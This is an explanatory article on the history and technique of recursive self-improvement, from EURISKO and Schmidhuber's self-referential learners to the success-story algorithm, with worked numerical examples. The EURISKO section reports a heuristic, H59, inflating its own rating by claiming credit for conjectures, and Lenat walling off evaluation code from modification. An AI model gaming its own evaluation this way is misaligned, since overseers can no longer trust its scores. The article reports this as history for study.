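# Recursive self-improvement since 1987: provably optimal and practical self-modifying programs

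## What recursive self-improvement means, and what existed before 1987

In recursive self-improvement, a computer program changes itself to perform better, and some of those changes also make it better at finding the next ones. Some designs keep a change only after a mathematical proof that it is worth making, while others try it out and keep it if the results look good. The main line of work runs from Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis on programs that learn how to learn to the coding agents of 2026, which rewrite parts of their own software. An important forerunner, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, was running by the start of the 1980s.

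People care about such programs largely because of an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid every human at intellectual work could design an even better machine. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human ability far behind.

### From learning to recursive self-improvement

A program that sorts lists of numbers might contain two sorting methods, time them both, and use whichever has been faster so far on lists of similar length. This is ordinary learning, because the program's behaviour changes with experience but its instructions, including the rule to use the faster method, stay the same.

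If the program also has an editor, a second piece of code that can rewrite the sorting code, it can modify itself. A self-modification is any change, useful or not, that a program makes to its code, its weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), its rule for choosing actions, or its goal. Renaming a variable counts, and so does a rewrite that makes sorting slower.

Self-improvement is self-modification that raises performance by some stated measure. Suppose the editor replaces a sorting method that compares every pair of items with one that splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them. Sorting 1,000 numbers now takes fewer than 10,000 comparisons instead of 499,500.

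The editor itself is still the old one. Suppose one in a hundred of the edits it proposes helps. If the program now runs the editor on the editor's own code, and one in twenty of the new version's edits helps, then each later search for a better sorting method takes a fifth as many tries on average. The self-improvement is recursive only at this point, because the program has also improved its means of finding improvements.

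Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes three levels with similar names but defines them differently. His "self-modification" is narrower, covering code that changes its own appearance to make it harder to copy or to hide a virus from detection software, without changing the underlying algorithm. His middle level includes programs that tune themselves against a fixed score, with gains that become smaller and rarer over time. At the top level, the system has to get "better at getting better", and Yampolskiy also requires its gains to grow over time, without diminishing returns. In 2015 he knew of no working example. If we require only that the means of improvement improve, some real programs qualify.

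A program can work on its own code without being capable of recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy's example is an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Running it on itself might make it 20% faster, and a second pass might add 3% (both figures are his guesses). After a few more passes there is nothing left to gain, because each pass makes the compiler faster without giving it any new ways to optimise code. Yampolskiy also excludes buying more hardware, such as memory, because that only makes the system larger, but he allows that a system that engineers a faster kind of memory may have improved its ability to improve itself.

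### When a change is worth making

To analyze whether a program should change itself, theorists describe it as an agent, which repeatedly observes and acts. Its *policy* is the rule that maps everything it has seen so far to its next action. The sorter that times its two methods never changes its policy by this definition, however much it learns, because the policy takes all past timings as input. The agent's *utility function* is a formal measure of how good a course of events is. In this example, the sorter's utility function gives one point for each list sorted.

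Suppose the program has three time steps left and sorts one list per step. If it carries on, it earns 3 points. If it spends the first step rewriting its code, it earns nothing in that step. The rewrite has an 80% chance of working, in which case the program sorts two lists in each of the two remaining steps and earns 4 points, and a 20% chance of making no difference, in which case it earns 2. The average weighted by probability, called the *expected utility* of rewriting, is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6. This is more than 3, so rewriting is the better choice.

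That sum treats a point in the third step as equal to a point now. Many formal models instead use a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies utility once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, carrying on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and rewriting is worth 1.8 × (0.9 + 0.81), or about 3.08. With γ = 0.5, the figures are 1.75 and 1.35, so the agent does better to leave its code alone. The rewrite improves the agent equally in both cases, but it gives up utility in the first step to gain more later, so an agent that discounts the future steeply has little reason to make it.

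### The acceptance rule

In practice, nobody gives the program that 80% figure, so it needs an *acceptance rule*, which is a way of deciding whether to keep a proposed change. This rule determines which changes the program keeps and what kinds of mistakes come with them, so systems that otherwise have little in common can be compared by their acceptance rules.

A rule may require a proof or a test. Under a proof rule, the program starts from axioms that describe its own code, its hardware and its surroundings, and it keeps a change only after proving from them that the change raises expected utility. For the sorter, such a proof would cover every possible list, including those nobody has tried. But the guarantee holds only if the axioms are accurate, and the program may be unable to find a proof for a useful change. Under a test rule, the program runs the new version on, say, 200 lists and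 keeps it if it performs better than the old one. This usually takes far less computation, and it works on code that nobody knows how to analyse. But if none of the 200 lists contains repeated numbers, the test will miss a new version that fails only on lists that do. Yampolskiy considers searching all possible source code for a provable improvement optimal in theory but infeasible in practice, and he derives Schmidhuber's later Gödel machine from this approach. He describes an alternative in which a system has enough scientific competence to engineer and test its own replacement.

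Either way, somebody has to define "better". In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy asks how to compare two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker, and he concludes that every change trades a gain in one place for a loss in another. This is surely too strong, since deleting an instruction that does nothing makes nothing worse, but even the faster sorting method partly supports him, because merging normally takes extra memory. He also passes on the researcher Hugo de Garis's worry that if some parts of a system evaluate all the others, nothing above those parts can evaluate changes to them.

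### EURISKO

That worry had already come up in practice. In 1976 Lenat finished AM (Automated Mathematician), a program he wrote for his doctorate. AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if a concept has few examples, try a more general version of it". By altering and combining concepts, it reached the natural numbers, then arithmetic and the primes. The journalist George Johnson, who interviewed Lenat, reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that the share of good ideas among AM's new concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10%. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute this decline to AM's inability to create new heuristics for the fields it had opened. Lenat added some by hand, but the share rose only slightly.

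EURISKO was an attempt to let the program produce its own heuristics. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that each heuristic became a record with named slots, in the same form as the record for a mathematical concept or a type of weapon. A numerical worth rating, on a scale up to about 1,000, tracked how useful a record had been. Because heuristics were now stored this way, one heuristic could take another as input.

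Lenat describes a case in which a EURISKO heuristic called H12 had a long run of successes, which triggered another heuristic for generalising whatever succeeds often. EURISKO therefore built a variant of H12 by replacing an AND with an OR in the test for when the rule might be relevant. The variant passed that test much more often than H12 but was truly relevant no more often, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have blocked the mistake, and recorded how they performed. Two survived, including a rule against replacing AND with OR in that kind of slot. This is recursive self-improvement in the modest sense, because the program had changed how it would look for later changes.

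EURISKO took years to get that far. At first each heuristic had just two slots, IF and THEN, some containing more than a page of Lisp code, and edits to that much code at once almost always produced rubbish. Lenat divided the code among dozens of narrower slots until the average piece had shrunk from 60 lines to 3, after which a high percentage of the edits produced something usable. In about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts, but only 11 were valuable new heuristics, and none of those was a powerful rule specific to that field. Lenat also made the main control loop editable so that EURISKO could improve it, but this "always resulted in bugs".

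EURISKO is best known for playing a war game, the Trillion Credit Squadron version of Traveller. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, with some fifty design choices per ship and over a hundred pages of rules. EURISKO accepted design rules by testing them in simulated battles between fleets, some 10,000 by Johnson's count. After a battle, it listed the differences between winner and loser and proposed several design rules that would have favoured the winner. It checked these against recorded battles, and if more than one rule survived, it built new fleets that obeyed one and broke the others.

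Most human entrants brought about 20 big ships with one huge gun each. EURISKO's fleet for the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In the first exchange of fire, EURISKO typically lost 15 ships and its opponent 5, which left 81 against 15. It won the tournament, and after the organisers changed the rules it won again in 1982 with a quite different fleet. One heuristic that carried over from the first year to the second was to choose a nearly extreme design rather than the most extreme one. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stayed away.

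Lenat did part of the work himself. He typed in 146 game concepts by hand and supplied a starting fleet. The program ran for about 1,300 hours, and after every 12 hours or so he reviewed the output, removed heuristics he thought invalid and raised the ratings of those he liked. The rule for accepting changes therefore depended partly on his judgment. He estimated that he deserved 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and said that neither could have won alone, but there was no unsupervised run to check his estimate against.

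The winning designs also relied on what Lenat called loopholes. Under the game's rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew members and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Exploiting loopholes was acceptable in a tournament, but it became a problem when the same kind of search found gaps in EURISKO's own rating system. H59, one of the first heuristics the program produced, soon had a rating of 999, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever a new conjecture received a high rating, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson calls this a heuristic that had learned to cheat, but its behavior can be explained without a motive, because EURISKO kept whatever scored well.

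Preventing this was hard because heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard that Lenat might write. He settled on a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This meant that the program could no longer improve that layer either.

Neither AM nor EURISKO set off an intelligence explosion, though Haase (1987) recalled in *Discovery Systems* that AM's early results had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close. In his 1983 paper, Lenat was still hopeful and thought the main need was a good language for writing heuristics. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) was bleaker. Lenat had expected computing time to be the limit, and had hoped it would be the need for new representations, but the paper concluded that both programs were "ultimately doomed" by how little knowledge they started with. It compared them to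 a campfire that dies out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. They lacked "consensus reality", the everyday facts that people assume others know, such as that water flows downhill. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) argued more generally that learning happens at the edge of what one already knows, and that EURISKO contained a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. From 1984 he worked on CYC, a project to enter that knowledge by hand, and he expected that by about 1994 it would be cheaper to let the system learn mostly on its own.

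He may have been right about EURISKO, but he made this diagnosis after the fact, when he had already committed a decade to the remedy. His 1983 results also fit a narrower explanation. EURISKO did best at Traveller and three-dimensional chip design, which few people had explored and where the program could easily test ideas by simulation. In elementary mathematics, which people had studied for generations, better heuristics were not enough for it to succeed.

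## Programs and networks that rewrite their own learning rule, 1987 to 1993

EURISKO's heuristics could rewrite one another, but Lenat had to keep a small layer of code out of their reach. In May 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber, then a student at the Technical University of Munich, completed his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*, on systems that learn how to learn, and then learn how to do that better, with no level at which the process has to stop. Schmidhuber (1987) argued that a handful of algorithms cannot capture learning, because a learner needs many strategies, each suited to particular circumstances, and they are too varied for a programmer to write them all down. He proposed that the system learn these strategies itself, treating every problem as at least two, which are to solve it and to improve the strategies used to solve it.

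The thesis has two approaches to this. One breeds programs, and the other lets a single system work on itself.

### Breeding the breeders

In genetic programming, a computer keeps a population of programs, say fifty that try to sort lists. It runs and scores them, then makes the next generation by copying the best ones, changing them at random and swapping pieces between them. The programmer normally writes this breeding procedure once and doesn't change it. But the procedure is also a program, so a second population can consist of breeding procedures, with a further procedure to breed those. Schmidhuber called this meta-evolution. In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, Schmidhuber (2020) recalls going on to a meta-meta-level and a meta-meta-meta-level.

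A sorting program's score depends on how well it sorts lists. A breeding procedure doesn't sort, so its score depends on how good the sorting programs it breeds become after a while. A program one level up scores well if it produces breeding procedures that produce good sorters. At any higher level, the score still depends ultimately on how well some program sorts lists.

The number of runs grows quickly with each added level. Suppose testing one breeding procedure means using it to evolve a population of 50 sorting programs for 100 generations, which takes 5,000 runs. Evolving breeding procedures on the same scale takes 5,000 such tests, or 25 million runs, and one more level brings the total to 125 billion.

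A single extra level is manageable if the learners are small. A few years later, the philosopher David Chalmers, then at Indiana University, tried this in *The Evolution of Learning*. He encoded learning mechanisms for single-layer neural networks as genes and used a fixed evolutionary procedure to select them by how well the networks adapted to a range of environments.

### Folding the levels into one

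Adding levels never removes the fixed part, because nothing above the top level can change it. Schmidhuber instead proposed applying some initial strategies to themselves. A program that can improve any program it receives as input can also improve its own code. The improved version can then work on itself again, so the next level up does not need a separate program. Schmidhuber wrote that such a system needs a representation of itself that lets it inspect and alter all its relevant parts, and some evolutionary pressure to organise itself to suit its environment.

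Schmidhuber called his designs of this kind PSALMs, for "prototypical self-referential associating learning mechanisms". They learn from rewards, an approach now called reinforcement learning, and he regards them as the first to apply learning-to-learn to reinforcement learning. The thesis also covers the bucket brigade, John Holland's method of assigning credit, in which a rule that fires passes part of its credit back to the earlier rules that enabled it to fire. A self-modifying system has much the same problem of assigning credit, since an early change may be valuable only because of later changes that it makes possible.

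Schmidhuber implemented a simple language that could refer to itself and extend itself, and put it under pressure to organise itself. He conceded that the few results showed no concrete case of self-reference, and that his computers were clearly too weak to make meaningful self-reference likely in a reasonable time. He described the thesis as inspiration rather than practical guidance, and its abstract mentions no trial of meta-evolution.

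### The claim to be first

In *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, the slides for a 2017 talk, Schmidhuber called the thesis the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI". He contrasted it with Good's 1965 argument, which he considers informal remarks. He also did not count the evolution strategies that Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed in the 1960s as true learning to learn, because they learn to adjust only a few settings, such as mutation rates. In his view, true learning to learn requires a learning algorithm written in a universal programming language, with instructions that can change the code in any computable way, and a surrounding framework that lets only useful changes survive.

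EURISKO complicates the case for Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis. Its heuristics were written in Lisp, a universal language, and years before the thesis it had changed how it searched for later changes. Schmidhuber credits EURISKO in the thesis as a source of ideas. In his favour, EURISKO relied on Lenat's pruning and so lacked a framework that reliably kept only useful changes, but Schmidhuber had not shown such a framework working in 1987 either.

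Whether the claim is true depends on what "design" means. The thesis's general plan for opening every level of learning to change goes beyond anything Good or Lenat had written. But Lenat had the first running program that improved its own way of improving, even if only modestly.

### A network that reads and writes its own weights

By 1992 Schmidhuber had applied the idea to neural networks. A neural network consists of units, each holding a number, and weighted connections between them. In a recurrent network the units also feed back into one another, so their values depend on those at the previous time step, which lets the network process sequences. Usually a separate, fixed algorithm sets the weights. Schmidhuber thinks of the weights as the network's program, so a network that changes its own weights is a program that rewrites itself.

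In 1991 he had built a system in which one network changed the weights of another. The next year he merged the two. Schmidhuber (1993), in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, gives every connection a binary address and adds some special units to an ordinary recurrent network:

| Units | Direction | Content |
|---|---|---|
| *eval* | input | the error at the previous step (target minus output) |
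| *ana* | output | the address of a weight to read |
| *val* | input | the current value of that weight |
| *mod* | output | the address of a weight to change |
| *Δ* | output | the amount to add to it |

A network with 1,000 connections needs ten *ana* units and ten *mod* units, because ten binary digits give 1,024 addresses. The simpler scheme of one unit per connection cannot work, because every new unit adds several connections, so the weights would always outnumber the units.

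The network changes the weight *w* of a connection by this rule:

w(t+1) = w(t) + Δ(t) · g(‖adr(w) − mod(t)‖²)

Here adr(w) is the connection's address, and the double bars denote its distance from the address on the *mod* units. The function g equals 1 when the two addresses match and is almost 0 when they differ. If the *mod* units output 1, 0, 1 and Δ is −0.1, a weight of 0.4 at address 101 drops to 0.3, while the weight at address 100 stays practically the same. The connections that lead to the *mod* units also have addresses, so the network can change how it makes later changes, and one set of weights replaces the whole tower of levels.

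At first the weights are random and the self-modifications are useless. Training adjusts only the starting weights, using gradient descent, which shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The network runs through a sequence, altering itself as it goes, and the training algorithm adds up the squared errors from all the steps. It then calculates how a slight increase in each starting weight would have changed that total, including through its effect on every later self-modification. After many sequences, the starting weights should lead to self-modifications that reduce the error, possibly by a better method than gradient descent.

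The error measure, the gradient procedure, and the mechanism for reading and writing weights stay fixed. Schmidhuber accepted that "there is no way of making everything adaptive", because the system must always favour algorithms that lead to better evaluations. Lenat had learned something similar when H59 raised its own rating.

The training algorithm tracks how each current weight depends on each starting weight. For n connections, this means n² numbers and on the order of n² log n operations per time step. With 1,000 connections, that is a million numbers and roughly ten million operations, ignoring constant factors. (The introductions to two companion papers give n log n, but the derivation in one of them, Schmidhuber's *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, gives n² log n.) Schmidhuber also expected the error to have many local minima, which are settings of the starting weights that no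 small adjustment improves, although much better ones exist elsewhere.

Schmidhuber reported no experiments on the network in these papers. In the other companion paper, *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change* (1993), he claims the first neural network with potential control over all the adaptive parameters that govern its behaviour, but he presents it as a thought experiment and leaves testing for the future. A recent hobby-scale re-implementation by the software project cybertronai shows what such a test might look like. The network sees all four input pairs of a logical function, such as AND or XOR, with the correct answers, and then has to answer for the same pairs without help. Only its weights can carry the information about which function it was shown, so it has to write that information into them.

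### The 2022 revival

Schmidhuber remarked in 1993 that he could not tell each of his synapses what value to take. He seemed able to affect them only indirectly, by creating "keys" and "entries" to associate with each other. His group's modern version of the network works in much this way. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, dropped the individual addresses and let the network change a whole matrix of weights W at once. At each step, the layer receives an input x and computes:

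y, k, q, β = W φ(x)

v̄ = W φ(k)

v = W φ(q)

W_new = W + σ(β) (v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

The function φ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one. The matrix produces the ordinary output y, a key k, a query q and a learning rate β, which σ maps to a value between 0 and 1. The layer computes the matrix's current outputs for the key (v̄) and the query (v), then changes the matrix so that its output for the key moves towards v. The symbol ⊗ is the outer product, which multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other to fill a table.

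With two inputs and two outputs, W has seven rows of two numbers: two rows for y, two for k, two for q and one for β. Suppose the rows for y are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and that φ(k) = (0.8, 0.2), φ(q) = (0.2, 0.8) and σ(β) = 0.5.

- The block returns v̄ = (0.8, 0.4) for the key and v = (0.2, 1.6) for the query.
- The difference v − v̄ is (−0.6, 1.2), and half of that is (−0.3, 0.6).
- The outer product with (0.8, 0.2) has the rows (−0.24, −0.06) and (0.48, 0.12).
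- Adding it to the block gives new rows (0.76, −0.06) and (0.48, 2.12).

The block now returns about (0.60, 0.81) for the same key, a third of the way to the query's value. The other five rows change by the same rule, so the next key, query and learning rate are computed from the changed weights. In practice, Irie and colleagues use four learning rates, one for each group of rows. As in 1993, gradient descent trains only the starting matrix.

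Irie and colleagues tested whether self-reference helps by comparing their matrix with DeltaNet, in which a "slow" network continually changes the weights of a "fast" one. The slow network's own weights stay fixed after training. If another network is added to program the slow one, as the group had done in 2021, the weights of that added network are fixed instead.

In the image tests, a network sees a few labelled examples from each of five unfamiliar classes and must classify further images. Omniglot contains handwritten characters, and Mini-ImageNet contains photographs. The game test uses six video games at once and scores agents on levels they did not see in training.

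| Test | No self-modification | DeltaNet | Self-referential matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, one example per class (% correct) | – | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Mini-ImageNet, one example per class (% correct) | – | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Mini-ImageNet, five examples per class (% correct) | – | 62.7 | 61.4 |
| Mini-ImageNet after a sudden switch from Omniglot (% correct) | – | 50.4 | 53.3 |
| Six video games, new levels (normalised score) | 15.3 | 18.6 | 20.0 |

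Changing weights at run time helped in the games. When the researchers reset the matrix to its starting values at fixed intervals, the score fell to 16.1, close to that of the version that could not modify itself. In Bigfish, the two versions performed about equally well when trained on that game alone. After training on all six games, the self-modifying version scored 9.0 on new levels and the other scored 4.7, which suggests that the self-modifying version was adapting to whichever game it was playing.

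The evidence for self-reference in particular is weaker. The matrix did no better than DeltaNet when there was a single kind of task, and its lead in the games was smaller than the variation between runs. The best evidence is its gain of about three percentage points when the dataset switched suddenly. The matrix was also slower, running 1,700 steps per second in the games against DeltaNet's 2,300. None of these tests measured whether the network's later self-modifications were better than its earlier ones, as recursive improvement would require. Irie and colleagues said they planned to design tasks that measure the ability to self-improve.

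### From one matrix to Hope

Researchers have since built on the matrix in several ways. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) uses it to learn one task after another, and describes the starting weights as encoding a "seed" algorithm for self-modification.

Gradient descent on the starting weights had remained the fixed part of the method since 1993. In *Self-Referential Meta Learning*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) replaced it with a rule that gives more computing time to whichever versions of a self-modifying network perform better. With this rule alone, the network learned to solve simple control problems and bandit tasks, in which a player has to find out which of several slot machines pays best. It also improved its own self-modifications. This approach is closer to the 1987 thesis than to the 1993 network because it uses selection instead of gradient descent. People still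 chose the performance measure and the rule for allocating computing time, but they no longer had to design a higher-level training algorithm.

Louis Kirsch's doctoral thesis, *Automating AI Research* (2025), which Schmidhuber supervised, develops this work further. Kirsch argues that people may only need to give an AI the ability to improve itself, including its own learning algorithm, since it could then discover all other capabilities. By the end of the thesis, he turns to large language models that propose hypotheses, run experiments and interpret the results. This approach is quite different because the model works on a learning algorithm from outside, as a human researcher would.

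The idea of a network that changes its own weights has since reached language modelling. In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, most of them at Google, observe that a language model learns almost nothing lasting after its training ends. They describe a model as a set of nested learning problems, each updating at its own rate. In a standard Transformer, the usual design for language models, the attention layers respond to every new piece of text, while the feedforward layers never change after training. Their model, Hope, adds memory blocks that update at different speeds between these two extremes, and combines them with a module that learns its own update algorithm.

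That module descends from the self-referential matrix, but has five linked memories instead of one. They store content, generate keys and values, and control the learning rate and how much the module retains. Behrouz and colleagues tested Hope on learning a new language, answering questions about unfamiliar documents and finding facts in very long texts, among other tasks, and they call the results promising. These tasks measure how well a model learns and remembers more than whether its way of changing itself keeps improving.

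*VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts the module to computer vision. Its self-referential update was unstable when left unconstrained, so the researchers added a scheme to control the size of each step, again limiting from outside how freely the system could change itself.

### Changes that nobody checks

In the gradient-trained networks, self-modification is checked only during training, when gradient descent favours starting weights that lead to useful changes. After training, nothing evaluates an individual change before or after the network makes it. If the network meets inputs unlike those it trained on, it may overwrite weights it depends on, and it has no procedure for undoing the damage. Irie and colleagues also point out that nothing guarantees that the self-modifications will preserve the training objective in the long run.

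The improvements do not accumulate from one sequence or episode to the next either. Schmidhuber named this as a major criticism of his 1993 algorithm, which essentially discards the final weights after each sequence and returns to the starting ones. The 2022 game-playing agents likewise return to their starting weights after every episode. These resets do limit the harm a bad change can do.

As a simple remedy, Schmidhuber suggested comparing the final weights with the best set so far and keeping them if they did better. He wrote that performance could then only go up, though this holds only for the sequences used in the comparison. He ultimately wanted a system that learned from one continuous stream of experience instead of separate training sequences. Such a system never meets the same situation twice under equal conditions, so it cannot compare the old and new weights in this way. In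 1994 he proposed the success-story algorithm for such systems.

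## Keeping only the changes that pay: the success-story algorithm, 1994 to 1997

An agent that never meets the same situation twice can still track its total reward and the elapsed time. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) uses these two numbers to decide which changes to keep. Roughly, the agent keeps a change to its settings as long as it has earned reward faster since the change than before it. Otherwise, it restores the old settings.

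Schmidhuber called the approach incremental self-improvement. In a technical note of June 1995, the rule was called "environment-independent reinforcement acceleration", and by 1997 he and his colleagues were calling it the success-story algorithm. Schmidhuber's *A General Method for Incremental Self-Improvement and Multi-agent Learning in Unrestricted Environments* (1999) was based partly on the 1995 note.

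### One life without resets

Most reinforcement learning divides an agent's experience into trials. After each trial, researchers put the agent back at the start, and they usually ignore the computing time that learning takes. Schmidhuber's agent has a single life, from birth at time 0 to death at time T, and it may not know T in advance. Learning is one more action that uses up part of this life, so it has to bring enough extra reward to make up for the time it takes.

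Suppose an agent earns 0.20 points per step and can run a learning routine that takes 1,000 steps, earns nothing during that time, and then raises its rate to 0.25. The agent forgoes 200 points during the routine and gains an extra 0.05 per step afterward, so it breaks even 4,000 steps after the routine ends. If it will have fewer steps than that left, it should skip the routine. The success-story algorithm accounts for the missed reward because it measures the agent's average rate from before the routine starts. That average exceeds 0.20 only after those 4,000 steps.

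The standard theory of the time was of little use to such an agent. Q-learning, a common method, estimates how much reward each action in each situation will eventually bring. The proofs that it finds the best policy assume unlimited experience and usually also that the current observation contains everything relevant to what happens next.

### A policy that edits itself

In these papers the policy is the part of the agent that can change, and in the main design it is a table of probabilities. The agent has a row of program cells and some working memory for inputs and results. Each program cell has its own probabilities for the values it could contain, such as "add", "copy" or the address of a memory cell. The agent moves along the row, draws an instruction and its arguments according to these probabilities, and executes the instruction. At first every value is equally likely, so the agent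 behaves randomly.

Most instructions do arithmetic, jump to another cell or act on the environment. One instruction, IncProb, raises a single probability in the table. In one of the 1997 experiments, it raised the probability by 15% and then rescaled all of that cell's probabilities, including the raised one, to add up to one. With seven possible values, each starting at a probability of 0.143, a single IncProb raises the chosen value's probability to about 0.161. After many repetitions it can reach 0.994, but no higher, because the researchers kept every probability at 0.001 or above so that every instruction remained possible.

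IncProb is one of the values in the table, so the agent can make itself more likely to use IncProb, or to use it on particular cells. In *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies*, Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph (1997) call a policy that contains the adjustable parts of its own learning algorithm a "self-modifying policy". The 1994 version also had instructions for lowering a probability and for reading one, so the agent could inspect its own table.

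Another special instruction, EndSelfMod, closes a series of changes. Its argument sets how many non-zero rewards the agent must receive before it checks whether the changes have helped. Until then, the agent cannot modify itself again. The policy thus has some control over when it is evaluated.

### Checkpoints, the stack and the test

The agent records its changes on a stack, a pile from which it can only take the top item. Before it alters any probabilities, it puts a copy of the old ones on the stack. The stack also holds checkpoints, each of which records a time and the total reward up to that time. At an evaluation, the agent does the following:

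1. If the stack has no checkpoint, it adds one for the present moment and carries on.
2. Otherwise it calculates its reward per step since the latest checkpoint, and its reward per step since the checkpoint before that (or since birth, if there is only one).
3. If the first rate is higher, it keeps everything, adds a checkpoint for the present and carries on.
4. If not, it restores the probabilities it has saved since the latest checkpoint, deletes that checkpoint and goes back to step 1.

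Let R(t) be the total reward up to the present time t, and let v1, v2 and so on be the surviving checkpoints, oldest first. At the end of every evaluation, the following holds:

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(v1)]/(t − v1) < [R(t) − R(v2)]/(t − v2) < …

Suppose the agent has collected 10 points by its first checkpoint at time 100, 40 points by its second at time 200, and 60 points now, at time 300. Its rate since birth is 60/300, or 0.20. Since the first checkpoint it is 50/200, or 0.25, and since the second it is 20/100, or 0.20. The last rate should be the highest but isn't, so the agent undoes the changes it made after time 200. It then compares the rate since the first checkpoint with the rate since birth. Because 0.25 is higher than 0.20, it keeps the change it made after time 100. The agent then adds a new checkpoint at time 300.

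The test compares only the rates since the last two remaining checkpoints, yet the whole chain of inequalities holds afterwards. The rate since v1 is an average of the rate between v1 and v2 and the rate since v2, so the rate since v2 can exceed that average only if it also exceeds the rate between v1 and v2. The agent is therefore checking whether it has done better since the latest checkpoint than in the stretch just before it, and each earlier stretch passed the same check when it ended. In the example, the three stretches have rates of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20. Removing the second checkpoint merges the last two stretches, which leaves rates of 0.10 and 0.25.

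A change kept at one checkpoint can still be undone at a later one. Suppose the agent reaches 90 points by time 400. The latest stretch has a rate of 0.30, so the agent keeps all its changes and adds a checkpoint. It then earns only 5 points in the next 200 steps. At time 600 the latest stretch has a rate of 0.025, so the agent undoes its most recent changes. The stretch since time 300 now has a rate of 35/300, about 0.12, which is below the 0.25 before it, so the agent undoes those changes too. The rate since time 100 is 85/500, or 0.17, which is still above 0.10, so the agent again keeps the oldest change.

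Restoring the table doesn't recover the lost time or reward. The poor stretch between times 400 and 600 now counts against the change made after time 100, even though later changes may have caused it. Schmidhuber intended this as a solution to the problem of assigning credit. An early change is also judged by the results of the later modifications it leads the agent to make, so the agent needs no separate method for evaluating learning, learning to learn, and higher levels of learning.

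The 1994 report describes a top level that the agent cannot modify. This level tracks the ratio of reward to time and restores old probabilities. Like Lenat's protected layer of code in EURISKO, it prevents the program from rewriting the rule used to evaluate it.

### Undoing overlearning in a maze

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) tested the rule with two quite different kinds of learner in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*. Their method works with any learning algorithm, including Q-learning or a neural network, as long as the method counts the time the algorithm takes and can undo the changes it makes.

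Schmidhuber and colleagues used Levin search, which the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973, for their first learner. Levin search tries whole programs in a series of phases, doubling the time with each phase. Each program gets a share of that time in proportion to its probability, so likely programs go first and a program stuck in an endless loop cannot use up all the time. The researchers first ran it without the success-story algorithm, in a maze with 952 open squares. The agent could sense only whether the way ahead, to the left or to the right was clear. After about 97 million steps, it found a program for the shortest route. The program made the agent walk to the fifth opening on the left and turn left, and repeated this so that the agent did it six times in all. Two versions of Q-learning with similarly incomplete information had not found a solution after a billion steps.

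Levin search does not use what it learns from one problem to solve the next. The researchers therefore added a simple rule that raises the probabilities of the instructions in every successful program. They tested this adaptive version in a smaller maze with seven goals, each further away than the last. The agent had to find the first four goals in each of ten rounds, then the first five in each of the next ten, and so on up to all seven. It earned more reward for shorter routes.

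The table shows how many thousands of steps each method needed in the first round with each set of goals, and over the whole run. The adaptive methods kept their probabilities when a new goal was added.

| Method | Goals 1–4 | Goals 1–5 | Goals 1–6 | Goals 1–7 | All 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search | 8.7 | 1,024 | 10,530 | 27,820 | – |
| Adaptive Levin search | 13.0 | 487 | 192 | 289 | 1,820 |
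| Adaptive, with the success-story algorithm | 11.5 | 345 | 85 | 230 | 873 |

Adaptation produces most of the improvement over plain Levin search on the harder sets, and adding the success-story algorithm halves the remaining computation for the whole run. The algorithm helped most when goal 6 was added. The shortest program for goal 5 ended in a turn, while the best program for goal 6 needed a jump instruction in the same place. After goal 5, the adaptive learner favored the first program so strongly that it rarely tried the second. With the success-story algorithm, the long wait without enough new reward lowered the agent's reward rate, so the algorithm undid some of what the agent had learned from goal 5. Jumps became likely again, and the agent found goal 6 sooner.

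By the end of the run, the learner with the success-story algorithm had kept 63 changes to its probabilities, while the one without it had accumulated 996. The algorithm also made the choice of learning rate (how far each success shifts the probabilities) matter much less. The researchers tried 95 learning rates, from 0.01 to 0.95, and all of them led to solutions in an acceptable time with the algorithm, but only small ones did without it. The table compares each method at its best rate, so it doesn't show this advantage.

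The success-story algorithm didn't undo everything the learner would have been better off forgetting. In a variant of the experiment, the researchers erased the learned probabilities whenever they added a goal. The learner using the algorithm then took 6,230 steps over the last rounds of the four sets, compared with 9,920 when it kept its knowledge. Old knowledge had helped it find a solution quickly but made the best one harder to find.

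### Learning with the self-modifying table

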